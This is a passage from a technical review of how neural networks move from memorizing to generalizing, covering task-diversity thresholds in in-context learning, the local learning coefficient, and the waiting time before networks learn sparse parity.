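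The crossover comes when the two terms are equal. Setting $\eta=0$ and solving for $N$ gives

$$N^*=\left[\frac{\Delta C(M)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(M)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Suppose $\alpha=0.5$. The exponent is then 2, so the crossover time $N^*$ is the square of the ratio in brackets. A ratio of 100 puts the crossover at 10,000 steps, and a ratio of 200 puts it at 40,000. Adding tasks raises the ratio because the memorizing predictor has more to store and its advantage in loss shrinks. The crossover time therefore grows faster than linearly in $M$.

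By the same formula, the change within a run can be gradual. With $\alpha=0.5$ and a complexity gap of 6, the weight on the memorizing predictor is about 5 percent at a quarter of $N^*$, 50 percent at $N^*$ and 95 percent at $2.25\,N^*$. The rise from 5 to 95 percent takes a ninefold increase in training, and it looks abrupt only on a logarithmic axis that covers a much wider range.

### How well the formula fits

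Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula's three free parameters, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, to the outputs of trained transformers for 80 percent of the combinations of $M$ and $N$, and kept the remaining 20 percent for validation. They did this for 72 maps of behaviour, each covering 11 training runs, in regression, classification and the urn task. The maps differed in network width, number of examples and task dimension. In regression, the formula explained on average 97 percent of the variance in the transformers' predictions. Its weight on the memorizing predictor also had a correlation of 0.99 with the networks' measured position between the two predictors.

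That is a strong result for three parameters, but the $R^2$ is less informative at large $M$, where almost any mixture of the two predictors fits the network's output. The correlation is better evidence of where the crossover falls. Both tests used only sequences from old tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues have not yet extended the fit to new ones.

Wurgaft and colleagues had to adjust their measure of complexity for three classification conditions. When there were few tasks, compression gave the memorizing and generalizing predictors about the same size, although the networks strongly favoured memorizing. The researchers multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five to restore the fit. A short computer program may be hard for a transformer to implement, and compression does not measure that difficulty.

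They tested the formula for $N^*$ on the urn task. Crossover times did rise faster than linearly with the number of tasks. With up to 128 tasks, 100,000 training steps were enough to observe the crossover. They trained for 2 million steps with 256 tasks and 10 million with 512. In both cases the networks moved towards memorizing more slowly than predicted, so the formula underestimates the delay when there are many tasks, which is where it matters most for the threshold.

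The account also explains why larger networks can need more tasks before they generalize. As Wurgaft and colleagues widened the networks' fully connected layers, the fitted value of $\beta$ fell, so complexity counted for less and the networks kept memorizing at larger $M$.

### The local learning coefficient

Carroll and colleagues also explain temporary generalization by loss and complexity, but they measure complexity in the trained weights. Their measure, the local learning coefficient, is an effective count of parameters. Weights that can change without affecting the loss add little to it. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models with such redundant parameters. For a solution $u$ with average loss $\ell(u)$, the theory gives the total support $Z_n$ that $n$ samples lend to the weights around $u$:

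$$-\log Z_n\approx n\,\ell(u)+\lambda(u)\log n.$$

To estimate the local learning coefficient $\lambda(u)$, Carroll and colleagues sample weights at random around a trained network, favouring those with low loss, and measure how much the loss rises on average. A large rise indicates that the solution depends on precise settings of many weights.

The loss term grows in proportion to $n$ and the complexity term only as its logarithm, so a simple solution can lead at first and lose later. The theory favours ridge over dMMSE for as long as

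$$\frac{\log n}{n}>\frac{\ell_{\text{ridge}}-\ell_{\text{dMMSE}}}{\lambda_{\text{dMMSE}}-\lambda_{\text{ridge}}}.$$

With a loss gap of 0.001 and a complexity gap of 10, for example, the preference changes at about 117,000 samples. Halving the loss gap slightly more than doubles that number, to about 248,000, whereas it would quadruple the crossover time in the formula from Wurgaft and colleagues with $\alpha=0.5$. In both accounts, more tasks delay memorizing, but the length of the delay can differ considerably. Samples in the Bayesian theory also do not convert directly into training steps.

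Carroll and colleagues estimated the coefficient for fully trained two-layer transformers with different numbers of tasks. Among networks that ended up memorizing, it rose with $M$, as expected if they store more tasks. It passed the value for ridge at around the number of tasks where temporary generalization begins. Below that number, dMMSE is both simpler and more accurate, so neither simplicity nor accuracy favors approaching ridge first. Networks trained on many tasks had coefficients close to that of a network trained on unlimited tasks.

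The coefficient of the memorizing networks then levelled off above 32 tasks, which Carroll and colleagues did not expect. They suggest that these networks imitate dMMSE only incompletely. Their explanation also assumes that dMMSE's high complexity keeps networks away from it above the threshold. They could not measure that complexity, because the coefficient has to be estimated from a particular set of weights rather than calculated from the dMMSE formula, and no network above the threshold ended at dMMSE.

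In their runs, the error on new tasks was lowest at step 2,570 with 16 training tasks, 9,200 with 64 and 29,700 with 256. These times are a poor basis for a general law because each setting had only one seed. The learning rate was also rising until step 50,000, so later steps in this stretch changed the weights more than earlier ones.

### A fixed number of tasks or a moving boundary

Both trade-off accounts imply that every network should eventually memorize, because the evidence for dMMSE grows without limit. But Raventós and colleagues found that above their threshold, more training only brought networks closer to ridge. Carroll and colleagues do not resolve this conflict, but they list four possible causes: the network may be too small to store the tasks, training may be too short, the network may lose its capacity to change, or gradient descent may differ from Bayesian inference in some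 relevant way. The solvable model cannot be used to settle the question because it has no training steps.

Wurgaft and colleagues claim to refute the result directly. They trained regression networks on 256 and 512 tasks and tracked the networks' distance to both predictors. The networks generalized throughout 100,000 steps and moved closer to ridge, as Raventós and colleagues would expect. But they approached dMMSE faster, so on the relative scale, where 0 means ridge and 1 means dMMSE, they drifted slowly towards memorizing.

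A small calculation shows how both descriptions can be true. Let the two predictors be a distance of 1 apart, and let a network start 0.6 from ridge and 0.9 from dMMSE. Its relative score is

$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{0.6-0.9}{1}+1\right)=0.35.$$

If later training brings the model to a distance of 0.5 from ridge and 0.7 from dMMSE, its score rises to 0.40 even though it is now closer to both. Part of its movement toward ridge came from a general improvement in accuracy that would have reduced its distance to either predictor.

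The relative measure better shows which way a network is heading, but this evidence does not refute Raventós and colleagues' account. Wurgaft and colleagues classified these networks as above the threshold because the networks kept generalizing, and did not look for the crossing that defines $M^*$. If the crossing for their architecture lay above 512 tasks, Raventós and colleagues would also predict eventual memorizing. The distance to ridge also had not started to rise by the end of these runs. The claim that it would rise with enough training is extrapolated from the trend and from runs with fewer tasks, such as 64, where it did rise.

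The opposing evidence also has a weakness, because Raventós and colleagues lowered the learning rate during their runs, which could have stopped a slow drift. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the learning-rate schedule makes a large difference. At a constant rate, some networks stopped partway to memorizing. Gradually lowering the rate brought them closer to the predicted path. In regression, however, this worked with 500 warm-up steps, during which the rate rises from zero, but failed with 5,000. A network may therefore stay near ridge more because of its learning-rate schedule than because of the number of tasks it was trained on.

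Carroll and colleagues report data that bear on the dispute, though not for that purpose. Three of their networks above the threshold, with 362, 512 and 724 tasks, reached their lowest error on new tasks between steps 28,300 and 39,900, with at least 110,000 steps of training left. This could reflect a slow drift or random fluctuation once the learning rate reached its maximum. Most of the networks with 1,024 or more tasks reached their lowest error at or near the end of training.

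An experimenter who wants a transition at a known location needs to know whether $M^*$ depends on training length. If Raventós and colleagues are right, $M^*$ is fixed for a given network and training recipe, and a run above it keeps generalizing however long it continues. If Wurgaft and colleagues are right, the transition is a line in the plane of $M$ and training time, given by $N^*(M)$, so each value of $M^*$ applies only to a particular training length. The same network can then generalize at step 50,000 and memorize at step 5 million.

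The existing sweeps may be too coarse to distinguish these possibilities. If $N^*$ grows as the square of $M$, training for eight times as long would move the boundary up by a factor of about 2.8. The longest runs of Raventós and colleagues should have revealed that shift, even with values of $M$ that double at each step. If $N^*$ grows as the fourth power of $M$, the boundary would move by a factor of only 1.7, and the same sweep could miss it.

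A decisive experiment would first locate the crossing for one architecture, then train networks well above it, with several seeds, for perhaps a hundred times as long. It would record both absolute and relative distances, and repeat the runs with constant and falling learning rates. A sustained rise in the distance to ridge would show that the threshold moves, while a relative score that levelled off under every schedule would suggest that it is fixed.

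An experimenter could also train a network to copy the outputs of dMMSE at a large $M$ and then switch to ordinary training. If the network stayed at dMMSE, ridge would just be the solution that networks reach first. If it moved to ridge, gradient descent would favour ridge for a reason that the loss does not capture. The copied network would also allow the missing measurement of the local learning coefficient above the threshold.

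Until someone runs such experiments, the safer practice is to report a threshold together with the training length and learning-rate schedule that produced it.

### Varying the spread of the tasks

Task diversity depends on how much the tasks differ as well as how many there are. A network may learn less from a thousand nearly identical tasks than from a few very different ones. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested this by keeping the regression task but limiting the directions in which the task vectors could point. Every vector had length one and lay within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed direction, so 180 degrees allowed every direction. Each training sequence had a newly drawn task, so $M$ was unlimited. They trained networks with $\phi$ from 15 to 180 degrees in steps of 15, and tested them on tasks in all directions.

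Below about 120 degrees, the networks did well on the directions they had trained on and worse on others. Above that angle, they did about equally well in every direction, including those absent from training. The best predictor for the training tasks could not have done this, because it assigns zero probability to the missing directions. As with ridge above $M^*$, the networks generalized because they departed from that predictor.

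The angle did not change with the task's dimension, even at three dimensions, or with the network's depth, from two layers to ten. This makes it useful, because the threshold in $M$ depends on dimension and can depend on depth. It is a little surprising that dimension made no difference, because training within 120 degrees leaves out a quarter of all directions in three dimensions but only about 6 percent in ten. The angle therefore seems to matter more than the fraction of tasks left out.

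Other changes do move the threshold. With a noise variance of 0.25, the transition came at about 135 degrees, and a classification version of the task gave a similar value. Two nonlinear versions gave about 60 and 135 degrees, depending on how the experimenters drew the parameters. The 15-degree steps limit the precision of all these figures. Goddard and colleagues trained every network for 58,000 steps, by which time they considered training complete, so they did not test whether the threshold would drift over a much longer run.

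The number of tasks and their spread also interact. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks, varying both the spread and the number of tasks, from 4 to 2,048. Networks trained on few tasks did well only on those tasks. Networks trained on many tasks in a narrow range of directions handled new tasks within that range, while those trained on many tasks in a wide range handled new tasks in any direction. Networks trained on fewer tasks needed a wider spread to handle new tasks in any direction.

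In a Markov chain, the probability of the next symbol depends on the current one, and each Markov-chain task is a different table of these probabilities. Wurgaft and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues in which transformers trained on such tasks showed both a task-diversity threshold and temporary generalization. The networks could memorize or generalize, in either case by counting single symbols or pairs, so there were four possible predictors instead of two. A network may therefore pass through more than one transition, and a single score between memorizing and generalizing would not distinguish these transitions. Experimenters using these tasks need to specify which change of predictor counts as the event.

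## Sparse parity: input length and number of relevant bits set the waiting time

The transition in sparse parity occurs within a single training run, unlike the task-diversity threshold. The experimenter can delay or hasten it by changing two settings in the task generator, the input length $n$ and the number of relevant bits $k$.

### A nearly correct guess scores no better than chance

The generator picks a secret set $S$ of $k$ positions out of $n$ and keeps it for the whole run. For random plus-or-minus-one bits $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the label is

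$$y=\chi_S(x)=\prod_{i\in S}x_i.$$

The label is $+1$ if an even number of the relevant bits are $-1$, and $-1$ otherwise.

Suppose the relevant bits are the first three and a learner has found two of them, so it predicts $x_1x_2$. The square of plus or minus one is 1, so the prediction times the label is $x_1x_2\cdot x_1x_2x_3=x_3$. This is $+1$ half the time, which means that the prediction is right half the time, like a coin toss. The same happens with any two different sets $S$ and $T$, because the bits they share cancel and at least one random bit remains:

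$$\mathbb{E}\left[\chi_S(x)\,\chi_T(x)\right]=\begin{cases}1 & S=T\\ 0 & S\neq T.\end{cases}$$

A learner that tests sets by their accuracy must therefore try them one at a time. With $n=30$ there are 435 sets of two bits, 4,060 of three and 27,405 of four. Doubling the input length to 60 raises the number of four-bit sets to 487,635, about 18 times as many.

The difficulty lies in computing which set of bits fits the examples, rather than in getting enough examples. Each example contradicts about half of the wrong sets, so with $n=30$ and $k=4$, 25 random examples rule out every wrong set with a probability above 99.9 percent.

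### The statistical-query lower bound and its exceptions

Computer scientists make this difficulty precise with the statistical-query model. In this model, a learner never receives individual examples. It can ask for the average of any bounded function of the input and label, and it gets an answer that may be wrong by up to a tolerance $\tau$. Barak and colleagues state the lower bound for parity as

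$$\frac{T}{\tau^2}\geq\Omega(n^k),$$

where $T$ is the number of queries and $\Omega(n^k)$ means at least a constant times $n^k$. In plain words, a learner that works only with rough averages cannot do much better than going through all the sets.

The reason is easiest to see when each query requests the correlation between the label and some function $f$ with values between $-1$ and $1$. The squares of $f$'s correlations with all possible parities add up to at most 1, so at most $1/\tau^2$ parities can have a correlation above $\tau$. For all the others, "zero" is an acceptable answer, and the learner finds out only that $S$ is not one of the few sets whose parities correlate more strongly with $f$. With $\tau=0.1$, one query rules out at most 100 of the 27,405 four-bit sets, so the learner needs about 274 queries. Zhao points out that general queries need not be simple correlations, and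 the full theorem needs a more elaborate version of the same argument.

Gradient descent resembles such a learner because each gradient is an average over a batch, with a random error that shrinks as the batch grows. The resemblance is imperfect, and Barzilai and Shamir (2026) note in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* that for some learning problems, bounds of this kind provably mispredict what standard gradient methods need. The bound is therefore only a guide to how the wait should grow with $n$ and $k$.

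An algorithm with access to the examples themselves can avoid the bound. If the bits are written as 0 and 1, each example is a linear equation modulo 2 in $n$ unknowns. Gaussian elimination solves these equations and finds $S$ from roughly $n$ examples in about $n^3$ operations, whatever the value of $k$.

A small share of wrong labels makes that method fail. For noisy parities of any size, *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) cites an algorithm by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman that takes $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ time, which is still less than the $2^{\Omega(n)}$ statistical queries the task requires. Nobody knows whether polynomial time is possible. When only $k$ bits matter, researchers conjecture that no algorithm's running time can scale with $k$ substantially better than $n^k$. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed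 Analysis* (2025) states the conjecture as ruling out any algorithm that runs in time $n^{o(k)}$, even with unlimited examples.

Networks' tolerance of label noise also suggests that they don't learn sparse parity by Gaussian elimination, which fails when labels are noisy. Barak and colleagues randomly flipped up to 49 percent of the labels in a task with $n=50$ and $k=3$, and a network with 100 hidden neurons still learned the relevant bits.

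### How long networks take

Barak and colleagues trained 15 network configurations on fresh examples at every step. The configurations included two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden neurons, single neurons with wave-shaped response functions, and a network that multiplies $k$ weighted sums together. They combined these with input lengths of 10, 20 and 30, two to four relevant bits, batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three loss functions and three distributions of starting weights.

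For every combination, at least 20 percent of 25 runs reached 100 percent accuracy at one or more of the four learning rates tried. They did so within 100,000 steps, and the convergence time $t_c$ satisfied

$$t_c\leq c\cdot n^{\alpha k}$$

for small constants $c$ and $\alpha$ that depend on the architecture. Two further kinds of network met the same standard only with batches of at least 16: transformers, and two-layer networks with just enough neurons to represent the answer. The transformers also needed Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

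Five successes in 25 runs, at the best of four learning rates, is a low standard. It shows that gradient descent can learn the task in many settings, but a test of warning indicators needs runs that reliably learn it. With sufficiently large batches, nearly all runs of the 15 main configurations succeeded, so an experimenter can choose settings with a success rate well above 20 percent.

Under the formula, if $\alpha$ were exactly 1, doubling the input length would multiply the waiting time by 8 with three relevant bits and by 16 with four.

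### Evidence against random search

Barak and colleagues found several results that do not fit the idea that the network finds the relevant bits by random search. The growth of the waiting time does not rule out this idea, because guessing sets at random would also take on the order of $n^k$ attempts. If the network did search at random, no measurement during the plateau could be used to predict the transition.

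A random search is more likely to succeed on its first attempt than on any other single attempt, and 1 percent of searches finish in less than 1/69 of the median time. That would be about 10,000 out of a million searches, but Barak and colleagues ran a million training runs and observed no successes near the start.

Convergence time also depends far more on the starting weights than on the random batches. Runs from the same starting weights converged in similar times even with different batches, while runs from different starting weights took very different times. The time for a random search would depend on chance throughout the run, so it would vary even between runs with the same starting weights.

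Wide networks provide another check. If each hidden neuron searched separately, a thousand neurons should succeed about a thousand times as fast as one. Barak and colleagues varied the width from 1 to 3 million neurons at $k=3$, with 1,000 runs per setting. Convergence times levelled off at large widths, and more neurons mainly made very slow runs rarer.

Width helped more when Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, trained networks on a limited set of examples and started each neuron with most of its weights at zero. Wider networks needed fewer examples because some neurons were likely to start with their few nonzero weights on the relevant bits. Whether extra width moves the transition therefore depends on how the experimenter sets the starting weights and supplies the data.

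### The relevant bits are visible in the first gradient

If networks do not search at random, something must point them towards the relevant bits. Barak and colleagues found it in the gradient at the very start of training. Their simplest example is a single neuron that adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise (a ReLU neuron). All $n$ weights start at 1, and the loss is $-y\hat y$, where $\hat y$ is the output. Averaged over all inputs, the gradient for weight $i$ is

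$$g_i=-\mathbb{E}\left[y\,x_i\,\mathbf{1}\left\{\textstyle\sum_j x_j\geq0\right\}\right].$$

The last factor is 1 when the bits add up to zero or more and 0 otherwise, so it works like a majority vote. Multiplying $y$ by $x_i$ removes bit $i$ from the product if the bit is relevant and adds it if it is not. The gradient for a relevant bit therefore measures the correlation between the majority vote and a product of $k-1$ bits. For an irrelevant bit, the product has $k+1$ bits. The majority vote correlates more strongly with the shorter product. Barak and colleagues call the difference a Fourier gap, after the Fourier expansion of a function of bits as a sum of parities.

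For $n=31$ and $k=4$, the exact formula gives gradients of about 0.0025 for relevant bits and 0.00028 for irrelevant ones. The ratio is $(n-k)/(k-1)=9$, so knowing the first gradient exactly would identify all the relevant bits at once.

Training estimates this gradient from batches of examples. With a batch of 32, the random error in each entry is about 0.125, or 50 times the signal. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so reducing it to the size of the signal takes about 80,000 examples, or 2,500 batches.

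The waiting time depends on the input length $n$ and the number of relevant bits $k$. The gap shrinks in proportion to $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, so the number of examples needed to detect it grows roughly as $n^{k-1}$. Each additional relevant bit multiplies the required data by about $n$.

Barak and colleagues used the gap to prove that a two-layer network learns parity with an even number of relevant bits. The proof requires starting weights of exactly plus or minus one and batches on the order of $n^k$ examples, large enough that the relevant bits emerge in a single step, so it does not cover the small batches that produce long plateaus. For other starting weights, the researchers computed the gaps numerically over all possible inputs at $n=15$ and often found them comparable in size. They also observed that the gap can grow during training, which their theory does not explain.

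The network's design can remove the signal. A majority vote has zero correlation with any product of an even number of bits, so the gap vanishes when $k$ is odd. A bias, which is a constant added to each neuron's sum, breaks the symmetry that causes this. Some of the networks failed at odd $k$ without a bias.

### A growth equation with a long plateau

The gap explains where the signal comes from. To show why success then comes so suddenly, Barak and colleagues analysed a simplified product network. It divides the input into $k$ equal groups, each containing one relevant bit, computes a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the $k$ sums. With the loss $-y\hat y$, the average gradient is exactly zero for every irrelevant weight. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other $k-1$ relevant weights. If all of them start at the same positive value $w_0$, they follow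 a single equation:

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=w^{k-1}.$$

Small weights grow slowly because the product of several small numbers is tiny. For $k\geq3$, separating the variables and integrating gives the time to reach a value $w$:

$$t(w)=\frac{w_0^{2-k}-w^{2-k}}{k-2}.$$

As $w$ goes to infinity the last term disappears, so the weight becomes infinite at the finite time $w_0^{2-k}/(k-2)$. Starting from $w_0=0.01$, the equation gives these times:

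| $k$ | Time to reach $w=0.1$ | Time at which $w$ becomes infinite | Share of the time before $w=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | never | not applicable |
| 3 | 90 | 100 | 90% |
| 4 | 4,950 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 5 | 333,000 | 333,333 | 99.9% |

With $k=2$, the weight grows exponentially, and each tenfold increase takes the same 2.3 units of time. With $k=3$ or more, most of the time passes while the weight is still small. Each additional relevant bit makes the wait much longer and the final rise a smaller share of the total time.

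The equation also shows why the starting weights matter so much. Starting at 0.02 instead of 0.01 halves the wait to 50 for $k=3$ and quarters it to 1,250 for $k=4$.

To turn the growth of weights into a plateau in accuracy, one has to include the irrelevant weights. Let $n'=n/k$ be the number of bits in each group, and let all weights start at plus or minus one. The irrelevant bits add up to a random sum of size about $\sqrt{n'}$, which drowns out the relevant bit until its weight has grown to that size. Setting $w_0=1$ and $w=\sqrt{n'}$ in the solution leaves a share of about $(n')^{1-k/2}$ of the total time for everything that follows. Barak and colleagues prove a theorem of this form. For $k\geq3$, if $T(\epsilon)$ is the time at which the error falls to $\epsilon$,

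$$\frac{T(0.49)}{T(0)}\geq1-O\left((n')^{1-k/2}\right).$$

The network spends nearly all its training with an error of at least 49 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. With 100 bits per group, the relevant weights must grow about tenfold, as in the table, so the plateau again takes up roughly 90 percent of the training time for $k=3$ and 99 percent for $k=4$. The theorem assumes that the relevant weights start with a positive product, which happens in half of all random starts.

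The equation uses exact gradients, so the input length has no effect on when the weights become infinite. In practice, longer inputs lengthen the wait because small batches make the gradients noisy. Barak and colleagues prove that, with a suitable learning-rate schedule, about $(n')^{2k-1}$ steps are enough for training with batches of any size. This is an upper bound on the steps needed, and actual runs may be much faster.

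### The hidden progress measure and its control

If the relevant weights grow throughout the plateau, they should reveal progress that loss and accuracy do not. Barak and colleagues plotted the weights of individual neurons and found that the relevant weights drifted steadily away from the rest. The loss began to fall only once the relevant weights had overtaken all the irrelevant ones.

Such a plot requires knowing which bits are relevant, so it would be no use for forecasting an unknown capability. The researchers therefore also tried a hidden progress measure that needs no such knowledge, the largest change in any single weight since the start of training:

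$$\rho(w_{0:t})=\max_i\left|w_{t,i}-w_{0,i}\right|.$$

Random errors in the gradient push a weight back and forth, so the distance they move it grows with the square root of the number of steps. A consistent signal, however weak, eventually dominates these errors because it pushes the weight in one direction, moving it a distance proportional to the number of steps.

Weights move in any training run, so a rising $\rho$ means little on its own. As a control, Barak and colleagues trained the same kind of network on random labels, the strictest form of negative run because there is nothing to learn. There, $\rho$ grew as expected from random movement alone, and its curve clearly differed from the parity curve.

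The measure is uninformative early in training. In the example with 31 bits and batches of 32, if the gradient stays as it was at the start, the consistent push overtakes a single weight's typical random movement after about 2,500 steps. The largest of 31 random movements is usually more than twice the typical one, so the measure would stand out clearly from the noise only after 10,000 steps or more.

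Barak and colleagues wanted to refute the idea that the network learns by random search, and the difference between the curves is enough for that. They did not set an alarm threshold, measure lead times or count false alarms. They also define a progress measure very broadly, as any function of the network's state that helps predict the remaining time. Under that definition, the step counter of a program that tries all sets of bits in a fixed order would also qualify.

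Plateaus on other tasks can look different. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports that transformers learning to compute moving sums acquire a partial solution during the plateau. Their outputs become repetitive early in training and less so as performance starts to improve, which an observer could detect from the outputs alone. Parity has no partial solution that scores above chance, so it is a demanding test for indicators based on outputs.

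### How far the waiting time can be predicted

The formula $n^{\alpha k}$ predicts the order of magnitude of the wait, but variation between seeds limits how precise the prediction can be. Even at fixed $n$ and $k$, the distribution of convergence times has a long upper tail, because unlucky starting weights can make a run take much longer. To measure the trend, Barak and colleagues took the median of 1,000 runs at each setting, for input lengths from 10 to 40 and up to eight relevant bits. An experimenter who needs a narrower forecast can fix the starting weights and vary only the data.

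The formula also stops working at larger input lengths. On small tasks, the waiting time follows a power law in $n$, which is a straight line on a log-log plot. At larger $n$ the line bends upwards, so extrapolating from small tasks underestimates the wait. Barak and colleagues suspect that the weights drift during the long plateau, moving the gradient away from its initial value, which contained a clear signal. They used a constant learning rate in these runs, and a different schedule might move the bend.

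Reusing a limited set of examples changes the kind of transition. Barak and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden neurons on fixed samples of different sizes. Large samples gave much the same result as fresh data, intermediate ones led to grokking, and with very small ones the network never generalized to new inputs. More weight decay allowed the network to generalize from smaller samples, but too much prevented it from learning at all.

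The delay also depends on the optimizer. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) uses parity to compare training methods intended to shorten grokking, with $(n,k)$ set to $(400,2)$, $(100,3)$ and $(50,4)$. These tasks have 79,800, 161,700 and 230,300 candidate sets. Choosing $n$ and $k$ together lets an experimenter change the number of relevant bits while keeping the number of candidate sets within a factor of three.

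### Counting examples instead of steps

Later theory has narrowed the gap between what networks need and the lower bound. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a two-layer network learns parity from about $n^{k-1}$ examples when each update uses only the signs of the gradient entries and ignores small entries. Each example supplies $n$ gradient entries per neuron, and each entry counts as a query, so the total is about $n^k$ queries, which matches the lower bound.

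The network takes these examples in very large batches and needs only about $\log n$ steps. The wait can therefore be very short in steps even when the network needs a lot of data. An event time in steps for parity is hard to interpret without the batch size, and the number of examples is a better basis for comparing experiments.

Kou and colleagues compare their result with earlier ones, including a method by Suzuki and colleagues that adds random noise while training an extremely wide network. The table shows how each requirement grows with $n$, omitting logarithmic factors in the number of examples and all factors that depend only on $k$ or the target error. Here $s$ is the number of nonzero starting weights per neuron.

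| Result | Hidden neurons | Examples | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barak and colleagues | constant | $n^{k+1}$ | $n$ |
| Edelman and colleagues | $(n/s)^k$ | $s^{k-1}n^2$ | constant |
| Suzuki and colleagues | $e^n$ | $n$ | $e^n$ |
| Kou and colleagues | constant | $n^{k-1}$ | $\log n$ |

No method has low requirements in every column. Kou and colleagues also give their network an advantage by using $z^k$ as each neuron's activation function, which builds the number of relevant bits, $k$, into the architecture.

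Abbe and colleagues conjectured that $n^{k-1}$ is the best possible rate for ordinary fully connected networks of limited size when $k\geq2$, according to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), which treats the result of Kou and colleagues as matching this conjecture.

Wider networks can also work with less precise gradients. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) constructs two networks, at opposite extremes of width, that each identify the relevant bits in a single round of queries. A single neuron succeeds if the gradient error is below a constant times $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, the same rate as the Fourier gap. A network with one group of neurons for every set of $k-1$ bits tolerates an error that does not shrink as $n$ grows, but it needs 16,240 neurons for $n=30$ and $k=4$. These neurons are designed for the task, so the result is compatible with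 the small benefit that Barak and colleagues found from randomly initialized ones.

Most lower bounds concern an unknown set of relevant bits, which leaves open whether a network might find one particular set easy. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) rules this out for two-layer ReLU networks when the number of relevant bits, $k$, is large. The expected gradient is then at most $e^{-k/9}$, too small to guide training. The proof requires $k\geq72\ln(6rn\sigma)$, where $r$ is the number of neurons, $n$ the input length and $\sigma$ a scale constant. With 100 neurons, 30 input bits and $\sigma=1$, it would need over 700 relevant bits, more than the input contains. The theorem supports the general trend but cannot be used to predict the waiting time on the small tasks that experimenters use.

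### Transformers and intermediate steps

Barak and colleagues found transformers less robust than simpler networks. Newer experiments show that more data can unexpectedly delay a transformer's transition. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained transformers and ordinary multi-layer networks on parities in which about half of the bits are relevant, using training sets of fixed size. With a budget of 10,000 steps, adding unique examples could lower a transformer's final accuracy. Its accuracy on the training examples was also low, so it had learned too slowly rather than overfitted.

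In one comparison, Paren got a worse result after doubling the width factor and the number of steps and raising the number of examples from 8,000 to 240,000. The effect shrank but did not disappear when the number of steps grew in proportion to the data, so that each example appeared about 320 times on average. Adding data to make a transition come sooner could therefore delay it.

Paren also found that transformers performed better with noisy labels, while the other networks performed better on long parities. This comparison between architectures is less certain than the effect of data within one architecture, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width factor, and the two kinds of network used different learning rates and regularization.

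Showing the network intermediate results makes a larger difference. One can compute the product of many bits by multiplying pairs, then pairs of those products, and so on. Each operation is a parity of only two bits, which is easy to learn. A training example that includes these intermediate products is said to contain a chain of thought.

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyses parities in which $k$ grows in proportion to $n$. Without intermediate results, no iterative method with polynomially many samples and queries does better than chance. A transformer learns the task with batches only slightly larger than $n^2$ when training provides these results at first and then removes them over $\log_2k$ stages. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) similarly gives a much better learning guarantee for the parity of all input bits when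 the training data include the intermediate steps.

*Learning through Internalization* (2026) reports an experiment with 20 bits, nine of them relevant, which gives 167,960 possible sets of relevant bits. The experimenters removed the intermediate results one at a time, waiting each time for the loss to fall below a set threshold. Over these stages, the transformer's attention concentrated on the relevant bits. The training method can also change the order of learning. According to *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025), a transformer trained on worked examples learns the steps in sequence, whereas one trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, learns them all at the same time.

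## Variants of parity with several transitions or a gradual one

A training run on a single parity contains one transition, so it tests an indicator only once. The single-parity task also lacks a matching run in which the network learns the same bits without a plateau. Two changes to the task generator solve these problems. Mixing many parities at different frequencies spreads a series of transitions over one run, and adding simpler terms to the label lets a network learn the parity without the long plateau.

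### Many parities in one data set

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu et al., 2023) combines 500 parities into one task, multitask sparse parity. Each input has 500 control bits followed by 100 task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it determines the subtask. Each subtask has a fixed set of three task bits, chosen at random before training, and the label is their parity. The same task bits can therefore have different labels under different control bits.

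The task bits are random, but the control bits follow a power law. Subtask $i$ appears with probability

$$p_i\propto i^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

With $\alpha=0.4$, the most common subtask makes up about 35 percent of the data and the rarest about 0.006 percent. In a batch of 20,000 examples, the size Michaud and colleagues used, the most common subtask appears about 6,900 times and the rarest about once.

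In networks with one hidden layer trained for 200,000 steps, the loss on each subtask plateaued and then dropped suddenly, as with a single parity. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of subtask frequency, and the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly.

The average hides the drops because most subtasks contribute very little to it. The 100 most common subtasks cover about 94 percent of the data, so the other 400 transitions together lower the average loss by only about 6 percent of its starting value. On a related task, *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports that the transition in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as that of the median subtask.

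In this task each example depends on one subtask, so the transitions are easy to separate. They are harder to separate in language models. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes and found that the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes.

### How frequency sets the time of each transition

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derived the timing from a simplified network. Their model already contains the correct parity function for every subtask, which they call a skill, and it only has to learn how strongly to use each one. That strength is a product of two weights, $R_i=a_ib_i$, in imitation of a network with two layers. For labels of plus or minus one, the average loss is

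$$L=\frac12\sum_i p_i\left(1-a_ib_i\right)^2.$$

If $a_i$ and $b_i$ start out equal, gradient descent with a small learning rate $\eta$ changes the strength at the rate

$$\frac{dR_i}{dt}=2\eta\,p_i\,R_i\,(1-R_i).$$

Growth is slow at first because $R_i$ is small, and slow again at the end because $1-R_i$ is small. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

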